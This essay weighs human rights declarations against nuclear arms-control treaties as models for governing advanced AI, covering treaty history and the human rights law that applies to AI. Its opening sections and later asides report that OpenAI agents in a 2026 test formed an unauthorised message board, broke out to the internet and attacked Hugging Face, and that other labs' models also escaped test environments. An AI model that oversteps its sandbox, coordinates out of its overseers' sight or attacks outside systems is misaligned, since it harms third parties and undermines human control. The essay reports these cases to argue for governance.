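# Human rights declarations and arms-control treaties as models for governing advanced AI

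## The question, the two models and how to judge them

International governance of artificial intelligence means rules for AI that hold across borders, and the bodies that apply them. Much of the debate since 2023 has concerned advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that developers are trying to build. No treaty yet limits how capable such systems may become or specifies how developers must contain them. People who want such a treaty usually look to a precedent, and two are cited often. One is the body of human rights law that grew from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. The other is the set of treaties that limit or ban nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

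### Who wants which precedent

The nuclear model has the better-known supporters. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and others at his company have argued that AI needs an international regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed an equivalent of the IAEA to promote the safe use of AI, and that Altman had also suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The two agencies have quite different powers. The Commission licenses reactors in one country and can order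 them to shut down, while the IAEA has no licensing power and can only inspect what states have agreed to let it inspect and report what it finds.

Others want to copy a treaty. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. In his version, only states with good enough domestic regulation could hold powerful AI chips. The American journal Foreign Affairs described the plan in September 2026, in an article that the Romanian news channel Digi24 summarised in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an AI treaty under which countries would inspect one another, modelled on the agreements between Washington and Moscow. *The Nuclear Threat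 Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump*, a Rim Country Gazette blog post, reported his proposal in October 2026.

Advocates of a human rights foundation worry instead about the person whom an automated system watches, misjudges or turns down for a benefit, and they want a common statement of what governments and companies owe that person. They can also point to duties that most states have already accepted, which advocates of an AI inspectorate cannot do.

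Some writers oppose any such agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start by observing that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. That is true, but it does not settle whether to seek an agreement, since nuclear weapons also increased state power and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over them for decades.

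### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, describes how this happened. The test environment had no internet access, and OpenAI had set the agents a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents used an internal OpenAI repository to create an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there and divided into teams. Eventually they exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face for information that would help them finish the task.

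By September Anthropic, Google and Meta had, like OpenAI, disclosed that some of their advanced models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. That month Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was urging rival developers to slow down together so that regulators could catch up, an idea known as "pacing the frontier". In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth contrasted this idea with President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese government's view that it cannot ease off while it is slightly behind.

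### Terms

The two precedents differ in legal form. A declaration is a statement that governments adopt together without a legal duty to follow it. Lawyers count declarations as soft law, along with recommendations such as the one on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Signing is usually only a first step. The state takes on the obligations when it ratifies the treaty, meaning that it formally consents, in many countries after a vote in parliament. A treaty does not bind states that stay outside it, and as a rule it does not bind companies either. Its rules apply to a private company when the state where the company operates writes them into national law. This step matters a great deal for AI because private companies do most of the building.

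A regime is a treaty or declaration together with the bodies, procedures and habits that apply it. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement is what other parties or institutions do to a party that has broken them. Verification and enforcement are distinct, though people often confuse them. Inspectors can detect a violation that no one punishes, and governments can impose sanctions over a suspected violation that no inspector has confirmed.

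A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military ends, or both harmless and harmful ones. Uranium enrichment is a standard example because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. AI is also dual-use, and it is a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it across most of the economy, like electricity or computing. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy can run the model, and a developer that publishes them cannot recall them.

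### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword, scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works in English that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation, and works that wanted existing law to cover particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons. Excluding the general discussions probably left fewer works that reject the comparison outright, so the 43 may lean towards writers who expected to learn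 something from it.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, beginning with the early development of a transformative technology. Writers in this area study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war, and they disagree about secrecy. Grace examines the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research quiet before the bomb existed and judges their success limited or ambiguous. Ord points to the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a long lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy may even do harm, because it damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation depends on.

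Scholars of international security and strategy mostly avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, reasoning that AI is not a weapon system, but they still borrow from arms-race theory. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of patent races and found that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from rushing for dominance because the others could attack its AI infrastructure.

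The IAEA is the most popular model in work on international institutions and agreements, and also the most criticised. Most of the studies that discuss it focus on its limits: its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software that spreads and changes quickly, the influence of private developers, and the lack of a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of these writers would rather combine functions from several bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Baker is more hopeful about verification than most, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware.

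Domestic safety regulation is the newest and most optimistic of the four areas, and the measures it covers don't need a treaty. Wasil and colleagues recommend a principle from nuclear safety under which developers must show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance. Others examine nuclear liability law, which channels accident claims to the operator and often requires insurance, or the reporting systems that help reactor operators and airlines learn from near misses.

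Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. Nuclear history gives analysts a vocabulary for strategic competition, which helps even when it shows that two situations differ. It also provides warnings about what will not work and widens the range of proposals that people take seriously. Governments in 1946 discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so an equally drastic plan for AI can at least be discussed.

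Hatz is right about this, but it leaves the harder question open. A comparison meant as a warning needs little resemblance between the two cases, and one meant to broaden the imagination needs even less. A proposal for an inspectorate that works like the IAEA needs much more, starting with something inspectors can find and count. Hatz also distinguishes the first two uses from directly transferring a policy. She adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it. Early papers drew on the 1940s, while more recent ones draw on the later decades of treaties and safety regulation.

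### The case against the nuclear analogy

The Foreign Affairs article, as rendered at length in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, is more critical of the comparison. The more interesting of its two objections is that the comparison makes nuclear arms control look more successful than it was. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them now. The article attributes this to many causes besides the treaty and its inspectors, which admirers of the regime credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland balked at the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan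 got the bomb because they wanted it badly enough to withstand pressure. Luck also mattered. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

This history is good evidence against the idea that institutions held back the bomb by themselves, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. A government weighing the cost of a weapons programme also wants to know whether its neighbours are building one, and inspectors help it find out. Three of the four states that still built the bomb, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their bombs are therefore stronger evidence that the treaty failed to attract some states than that its inspections failed.

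The other complaint is that the technologies differ. Nuclear material is far easier to track and account for than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas AI is built by companies that have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate. Nuclear technology also has a fairly narrow range of uses, while AI is spreading into nearly every industry. The article adds a political difficulty, which is that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. It argues that this year's escapes from test environments are unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage.

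Gibbons compares who controls nuclear weapons with who controls AI. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies alone decide whether to release models that might eventually harm millions. But the president answers to voters and can face impeachment or officers who refuse an unlawful order, while the executives answer to investors. Gibbons also quotes a remark in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

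Gibbons then turns to surety, the US Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armed forces guard warheads so that they never leave custody, whereas AI companies earn money by distributing models as widely and quickly as they can. In July, OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test. She is persuasive on this, but surety is an owner's responsibility for its own arsenal, under its own government's rules. If surety is the main thing missing in AI, national regulation could supply much of it before any treaty does. LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task.

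*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also finds traditional arms control a poor fit for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities. It still favors joint action by states and suggests new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

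### Five questions for each regime

The treaties and declarations grouped under "the nuclear regime" and "human rights" differ widely. Both sides in this dispute tend to treat the nuclear regime as one thing, and it is easy to do the same with human rights. Asking the same five questions of each treaty or declaration makes them comparable.

1. What exactly does the regime rule out? A rule can forbid an object, a quantity, an activity or a purpose. The choice is awkward for AI, because the model that helps a programmer find a flaw in a company's software can help a burglar find it too.

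2. Whom does it bind? Treaties bind the states that ratify them. A rule for AI would have to reach companies, and a state that declined to join could offer those companies a home.

3. How does anyone know whether the parties comply? The means run from the parties' own reports, through satellites and complaints by individuals, to inspectors on the premises. All of them depend on a violation leaving traces that an outsider can recognise.

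4. What follows a breach? The possibilities include public criticism, a court judgment, the loss of trade or assistance, sanctions and military force. The Foreign Affairs account of South Korea and Taiwan suggests looking beyond the text of a treaty here, since the pressure that worked came from an ally.

5. What do the parties gain by joining? President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953 offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to turn it into weapons. Rivals may want something else, which is assurance about each other. Kluth compares them to the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory: both would do better if they cooperated, but neither can trust the other, so each has reason to defect. Players who meet round after round can settle into cooperation, and Kluth thinks that Washington and Moscow reached a stability of this kind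 through deterrence. He doubts that AI, which has advanced by leaps within a few months, will hold still long enough for the same thing to happen.

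## How the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was made, and what it changed

The Universal Declaration has thirty articles. They include a ban on torture and rights to life, a fair trial, free expression, work, schooling and an adequate standard of living. The General Assembly proclaimed it as a "common standard of achievement". As a declaration, it was not binding, and treaties with much the same content came into force only in 1976.

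### Drafting, 1945 to 1948

Some delegates at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which wrote the UN Charter, wanted the Charter to include a bill of rights. A conference committee left the idea to the future General Assembly, "if only for lack of time". Cançado Trindade's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* recounts that the UN's Economic and Social Council set up a preliminary body in February 1946 and then a full Commission on Human Rights, with 18 member states and instructions to propose an international bill of rights.

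Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of the American president, chaired the Commission and its drafting committee. According to the United Nations, John Humphrey, the Canadian director of its human rights division, prepared the blueprint and René Cassin of France wrote the first draft. Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng Chung Chang of China were the other leading figures. Roosevelt recalled in *The Promise of Human Rights* that the Soviet and Byelorussian delegates came to the drafting committee in June 1947 without instructions from their governments and took little part. They did accept that all men are equal and that men and women should have equal rights.

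The drafters disagreed about legal form. Some wanted a declaration, which treaties on particular rights could accompany or follow. Others wanted a convention with binding obligations. The drafting committee sent the Commission a draft of each and let it choose. In December 1947 the Commission began to plan a bill in three parts: a declaration, a treaty called a covenant, and measures for implementation. The declaration came first partly because it was the only part the Commission had finished by the end of its next session, when it had found no time to consider the covenant or discuss implementation.

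The General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social and humanitarian matters and includes every member state, then went through the draft article by article. It held 81 meetings on the draft in the autumn of 1948 and received 168 formal proposals for amendments. On 10 December the full Assembly adopted the text by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, as did Saudi Arabia, which had objected to the freedom to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was introducing apartheid. Governments that disliked the text could let it pass because it would not bind them. Several of the eight would probably not have joined a treaty with the same wording.

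### A list of rights without a shared theory

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, gave the best-known account of how people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights. In his introduction to a volume of essays that UNESCO published in 1949, he recalled them saying that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. He thought people could agree on what to protect without agreeing on the reasons.

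The essays came from UNESCO's 1947 inquiry into the philosophical basis of human rights. Havet (1947), in *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, told Roosevelt that UNESCO had sent a questionnaire to about 150 philosophers and received about 70 replies. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), puts the number of replies at around sixty. The respondents disagreed even about whether universal rights existed, which the British art historian Herbert Read doubted. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that critics had already destroyed the idea of natural rights on which earlier declarations rested.

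In *The Myth of Universality* (2018), Goodale disputes some later writers' use of the inquiry as evidence that human rights are universal, and the record supports him. UNESCO's experts sent the Commission a report on the replies in August 1947. That December the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the report to member states or use it in the drafting. According to Goodale, most members apparently did not know that the inquiry was under way. Havet, by contrast, described continuous contact between UNESCO's secretariat and the UN's human rights division. Both accounts can be right if the officials kept in touch and the delegates heard little of it.

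Maritain's point about agreement still holds, but what governments did in those 81 meetings is better evidence for it. Delegates with different ideas of human dignity could all accept Article 5's ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" because the phrase left open which acts it covered. The drawback is that judges have had to work that out ever since.

### From declaration to binding law

The Declaration entered the law through governments, which used it as a model for constitutions and statutes, and through judges, who cited it in their decisions. Cançado Trindade, a former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, wrote in 2008 that it had inspired more than seventy human rights treaties. He also described it as an authoritative interpretation of the human rights provisions in the UN Charter, which is a binding treaty. He admires the Declaration, and no one can say how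 many of those treaties and constitutions governments would have written without it.

Parts of the Declaration also reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In 1980 an American appeals court cited the Declaration in *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* when it held that torture by officials violates customary law. In 2004 the US Supreme Court observed in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* that the Declaration does not by itself impose legal obligations. The two rulings are compatible because the ban on torture binds states through custom, and the Declaration is one piece of evidence that states widely accept the ban. The Declaration also includes rights such as paid holidays, but it is much weaker evidence that custom requires those.

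The treaties took longer. Cold War divisions led governments to split the planned covenant in two, and the General Assembly adopted both covenants in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to respect rights such as fair trial and free speech from the start. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires them to work towards full access to services such as health care and education as far as their resources allow. Each covenant needed 35 ratifications to take effect, and both came into force in 1976.

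More than 170 states have now joined each covenant. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have each ratified only one. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992, and China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001. China has signed the civil and political covenant but not ratified it. In 1947 the drafters had planned a single treaty covering both sets of rights.

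### What each body can compel

Several kinds of body apply these rules, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Body | What it does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty committees | Independent experts examine the reports that each party must file, then publish recommendations | Nothing |
| The same committees, hearing individual complaints | They decide whether a state violated a person's rights, if the state has accepted the procedure and the person has tried the courts at home | Nothing directly; their "views" lack the force of a court judgment |
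| UN Human Rights Council | Its 47 elected member states debate abuses and appoint investigators | Nothing; a state can refuse to let investigators in |
| Universal Periodic Review, run by the Council | Governments question every UN member about its record roughly every five years | Nothing; the state chooses which recommendations to accept |
| Regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa | Judges hear cases against states that have accepted their jurisdiction | Binding judgments, often with compensation, which the state itself must carry out |
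| National courts | Judges apply constitutional rights, statutes and, in some countries, treaties directly | Orders to officials, such as the release of a prisoner |

The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the civil and political covenant, cannot order a country to change its laws, but its findings can still lead to change. In 1991 Nicholas Toonen, an Australian, complained to the Committee about a Tasmanian law that made sex between men a crime. The Committee found in 1994 that the law violated his right to privacy. The Australian parliament passed a statute to override the law that year, and Tasmania repealed it in 1997. The complaint worked because Australia's government was willing to act on the finding and its parliament had the power to do so.

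The European Court of Human Rights is much stronger, since its judgments bind states and a committee of governments supervises how they carry them out. But it is weak when a state stops cooperating. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, expelled Russia in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia then ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the heaviest penalty available left people in Russia unable to take new abuses to the court. Asia has no regional human rights court.

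### Do the treaties change what governments do?

It is hard to tell whether a treaty improved a government's conduct, because governments choose which treaties to join and often hide their abuses. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) used data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament, covering 166 countries over nearly forty years. She examined whether countries kept to the treaties they had joined, and then whether they behaved better than expected given other conditions, such as wealth, war and level of democracy.

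Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better ratings, but many violated their obligations. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had joined the Genocide Convention, as had 47% of the countries in one of the worst categories, which had an average of 64,000 to 128,000 recorded acts. After controlling for other influences, Hathaway found that no treaty was reliably associated with better practices and that several seemed to be associated with worse ones. Full democracies were a partial exception, since ratification there appeared to be associated with better conduct.

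She explains this by noting that a government that ratifies a treaty both accepts a legal duty and announces a position to the world. Where monitoring is weak, a government risks little by making the announcement, and doing so can relieve pressure for real reform. Her figures on the Torture Convention fit this explanation well. Among countries in the more democratic part of her scale, 49% of those with the best torture ratings had joined the convention, as had 51% of those with the worst. But only 2% of the worst-rated group had accepted Article 21, an optional clause that lets other states file complaints, compared with 42% of the best-rated group.

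Hathaway did not claim that treaties cause abuse. Governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. She also thought treaties might help in the long run by giving activists a public commitment to cite.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined both that last possibility and the direct effect of ratification. They covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and rated each on a five-point scale for political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, based on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Their statistical model controlled for each state's past repression, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy. It also included how many of the six main UN human rights treaties the state had ratified and how many international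 non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to.

Governments that had ratified more human rights treaties tended to be more repressive. For an average autocracy whose citizens had no links to international organisations, the predicted chance of "widespread" repression was 32% with no treaties and 46% with all six. In the starkest case, Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Links to international organisations were associated with less repression; with strong links and no treaties, the predicted chance fell from 32% to 24%. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify for show and campaigners then use the promise against them.

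The finding that ratification does harm is the less certain of the two. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the estimated effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit from organisations remained, but part of it may arise because a government that is easing repression also lets more of its citizens join such groups.

Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She measured rights separately, including religious freedom, fair trials, and protection from torture and child labour, and tried to correct for states choosing which treaties to join. She found improvements mainly in countries that were neither secure democracies nor secure autocracies. Citizens there have abuses to challenge and some chance of success through courts, elections and protest, whereas people in secure democracies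 have less need of a treaty and people in secure autocracies can rarely use one. In *Justice Lost* (2007), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had replied to earlier work of this kind that the case for treaties is weakest in repressive states, which most need reform.

All the studies that relied on the annual reports share a problem, which is that the ratings can stay flat while conduct improves if the reports' standard rises. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the people who write the reports have become stricter, looking harder for abuse and in more places, and counting more acts as abuse. Amnesty International did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had been abducting opponents for years. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights stated that some acts it had earlier classed as inhuman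 treatment might in future count as torture.

To separate the two, Fariss estimated each country's real level of repression, which nobody observes directly, from several sources. These included ratings based on the annual reports and records of extreme events such as genocides and mass killings, which their compilers revise as new information arrives. In earlier models, a given rating meant the same thing in every year. Fariss let the meaning of the report-based ratings change over time and used the event records as a fixed point of comparison. His estimates, for 1949 to 2010, show that respect for these rights has improved on average. They also show a positive link between respect for rights and ratification of the Torture Convention, the reverse of what earlier studies had found. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, found a positive link for human rights treaties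 more generally.

His argument may also explain why the earlier result weakened. Governments joined more treaties during the decades when, he argues, monitors grew stricter, so ratification could look harmful simply because both were rising. Adjusting for differences between years removes much of that shared trend, and this adjustment made the harmful effect in the 2005 study fade. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked whether State Department reports on 15 countries grew longer or more detailed after the countries joined the Torture Convention, and found no consistent change. But that check covered only three years on either side of ratification, which is too short to detect a drift over decades.

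The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute Fariss's conclusion that practices are improving, and Fariss has answered that they offer little evidence. His method depends heavily on records of mass killing, and massacres can decline without police torture declining. A positive link between ratification and better practices also does not prove that the treaty caused the improvement. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ratification makes governments behave worse. It gives some support to the view that treaties help where a country's people can use them, but little reason to expect a treaty to restrain a determined dictatorship.

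### Why enforcement is weak

Part of the weakness lies in the treaties. A state can often join with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter particular obligations. When the United States ratified the civil and political covenant, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18. It also declared that the covenant's main articles would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. Many governments file their reports to the committees years late, and some rarely file them. There is no world court of human rights. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals for a short list of grave crimes.

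Governments could have given the committees more power. To explain why they did not, Hathaway points to reciprocity, the ability of one party to answer another's breach in kind. If one country raises its tariffs in breach of a trade agreement, its partner's exporters lose money, and the partner can raise its own tariffs in return. But if a government tortures its own citizens, other countries usually suffer no direct loss, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own. They therefore have little reason to spend money or goodwill on policing the breach.

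States rarely use their right to complain about one another to protect anyone but their own citizens. No state filed a formal complaint against another with a UN treaty committee until 2018, decades after the first of these procedures became available. Qatar was among the first to do so, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, over measures that had harmed Qatar's own citizens. But in 2019 the Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over its treatment of the Rohingya minority, although the Gambia had suffered no injury itself. Most of the steady pressure on states comes from campaigners, journalists and the victims.

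### The UN bodies in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to stop participating in the Human Rights Council and funding it. The United States held no seat at the time, so the practical loss was money and influence. The same month, Nicaragua announced that it was leaving the Council, after UN experts had accused its government of grave abuses. In November 2025 the United States did not attend its own Universal Periodic Review. This was more serious, because the review cannot compel anyone and its authority rests mainly on every state taking part.

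Late and missing contributions to the UN budget have also disrupted the work of the treaty committees, which need paid staff and meeting time to examine reports and complaints. In December 2025 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said his office was in "survival mode". It had received about $90 million less than it needed that year and had lost around 300 jobs.

The legal commitments have lasted better than the institutions. The civil and political covenant has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General said it could do so only if every other party agreed, and the UN still lists it as a party. A government that dislikes scrutiny can boycott a meeting or withhold its contribution, but it remains bound by the treaty on paper.

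### What this path suggests for a declaration on AI

A declaration on AI could probably win wide support, as the 1948 text did, because governments with different philosophies can accept a list that does not bind them. To have a comparable effect, it would have to state what people are owed in terms that a judge or legislator could later apply. The Universal Declaration had its effect largely through national law and people who invoked it, so an AI declaration would do most in countries with independent courts and active campaigners. Its wording would also have to last: a ban on torture still makes sense after almost eighty years, but a limit on training compute might need revision within two or three.

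This route suits some AI problems much better than others. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by an automated system can complain, as Toonen did, and campaigners can take up the case. But if a company secretly trains a dangerous model, there is no victim to complain until something goes wrong. A declaration could condemn secret training, but it would give outsiders no way to detect it.

AI problems also differ in how much reason they give governments to hold each other to rules. When one government uses AI to watch its own citizens, it does little harm to other governments, so they have as weak a motive to act as they do over torture. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could attack computers in any country, as OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers in July. Other governments would have a direct interest in preventing that, so they might enforce rules against it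 in a way that they don't enforce human rights treaties.

The Covenants came into force 28 years after the Declaration, which would be far too long for rules meant to contain AI systems that change within months. But turning principles into law need not take that long. Governments took 18 years to agree on the Covenants and another ten to bring them into force, whereas the Torture Convention came into force three years after its adoption in 1984, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child within a year of its adoption in 1989. Much of the early delay came from rival powers bargaining over what the binding text should contain, and the United States and China could easily repeat it. The Commission's 1947 plan included a treaty and measures for implementation, but only the declaration was ready in 1948. Negotiators who want binding limits on AI would do better to draft the treaty and its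 inspection arrangements alongside any declaration.

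## Human rights law applied to AI

Many of the rights that a new AI declaration would list already bind governments. A ban on discrimination, for example, applies whether an official or a computer program rejects an applicant. Advocates of a human rights basis for AI governance therefore want states to start with existing law.

### The argument for starting with human rights

Kate Jones, an international lawyer, made the case for applying human rights law to AI in a 2023 paper for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. She argues mainly against relying on "AI ethics", the many sets of principles that companies, governments and professional bodies have written. These differ in wording and substance, so companies cannot tell what they must do and individuals cannot tell what to expect. Courts do not award remedies for breaches of ethics. Human rights law comes with treaties, decades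 of judgments and, in many countries, judges who can overrule a government. Yet many sets of AI principles never mention human rights, and of those that mention them, only about 15% use them as a framework. Jones also prefers human rights law because she thinks governments are now too divided to agree on new norms.

Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, and Megan MacDuffee Metzger had made a similar argument in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2019. They thought that human rights law already covered the most pressing worries about AI, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and divided responsibility between governments and companies. They conceded that states interpret some rights differently, but doubted that any new ethical framework would win as much recognition.

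International recognition of human rights has gaps that matter for AI. The United States and China have each ratified only one of the two main human rights covenants. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression, the rights that AI surveillance threatens most directly.

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, the AI researchers Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) observe that most research on fairness in AI comes from Western institutions, while the products reach people everywhere. Developers can therefore impose their own local values without noticing. The researchers see human rights as the best available candidate for values that people from different traditions can accept for different reasons. They also want researchers to ask who suffers harm, and how, before measuring bias in a model,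 and they cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software that found few explained why the bias was harmful or to whom.

Critics such as the historian Samuel Moyn think that the language of rights handles collective goods and the distribution of wealth badly. Prabhakaran and colleagues partly concede this, replying that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. They answer the charge that human rights are a Western imposition by noting that people have also invoked these rights against colonial rule and Western intervention. Both replies are reasonable, but the concession about collective goods matters for advanced AI because protection from a catastrophe is a collective good, and no one person has a better claim to it than anyone else.

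Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies build most AI. The usual response to this mismatch is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. For companies, this involves due diligence, in which a company looks for ways its business could harm people's rights, acts to prevent the harm, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. A company that cannot deal with every problem at once should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether it is reversible.

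A developer that followed this ordering would give a remote chance of mass death more attention than a likely but minor invasion of privacy. But the Principles are soft law, so a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a legislature has turned them into a statute, as France did for its largest companies in 2017.

### The Declaration as training material

Some developers have used the Universal Declaration more literally, as a source of instructions for training. In 2023 Anthropic published the list of principles, which it called a constitution, behind its Claude models. Several came from the Declaration, including one for choosing the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle from the list. A model then compared pairs of answers, also using a principle, and its choices served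 as the training signal. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the character and priorities it wants Claude to have and no longer includes separate principles drawn from the Declaration. OpenAI's Model Spec, a description of how the company wants its models to behave, affirms human rights in general terms but does not take its rules from the Declaration's articles. The Declaration's influence on training now seems to be mostly indirect.

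### How to weigh one right against another

In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019) objects to basing AI governance on human rights because the Declaration does not rank the rights it contains. Canca, a philosopher who founded the AI Ethics Lab, agrees that the Declaration is widely accepted and helps people notice problems. But she points out that people also agree about ethics when the discussion stays general. Everyone values health, justice and self-government, and the difficulty begins when two of these conflict.

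Canca's example is software that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves the right to life, but developers need patients' data to build the software, which affects the right to privacy. The two rights conflict only if engineers cannot fully protect privacy. In that case, with patients dying in the meantime, the Declaration does not specify how much privacy to give up. A utilitarian could at least apply the principle of minimising total harm. Canca expects a reader of the Declaration to fall back on national law, which differs from country to country.

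Jones replies in a Chatham House paper that lawyers have worked on this problem for decades. Most rights are not absolute, and treaties often state the grounds on which a government may limit them. The civil and political covenant, for example, allows limits on peaceful assembly if they have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety. Judges apply such clauses by asking whether the government interfered with a right and, if so, whether it had a legal basis and a legitimate aim. They then ask whether the interference was necessary, meaning that a milder measure would not have worked, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justified the damage to the right.

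These questions would give a hospital with Canca's problem considerable guidance. It would have to show that the law allowed it to use the records, and that it could not get the same result by asking for patients' consent or removing their names. If either alternative would work, the planned project would fail the test and the engineers would have to change it. Canca is therefore wrong that the human rights approach can offer no further guidance here, at least once one looks beyond the Declaration to later treaties and judgments.

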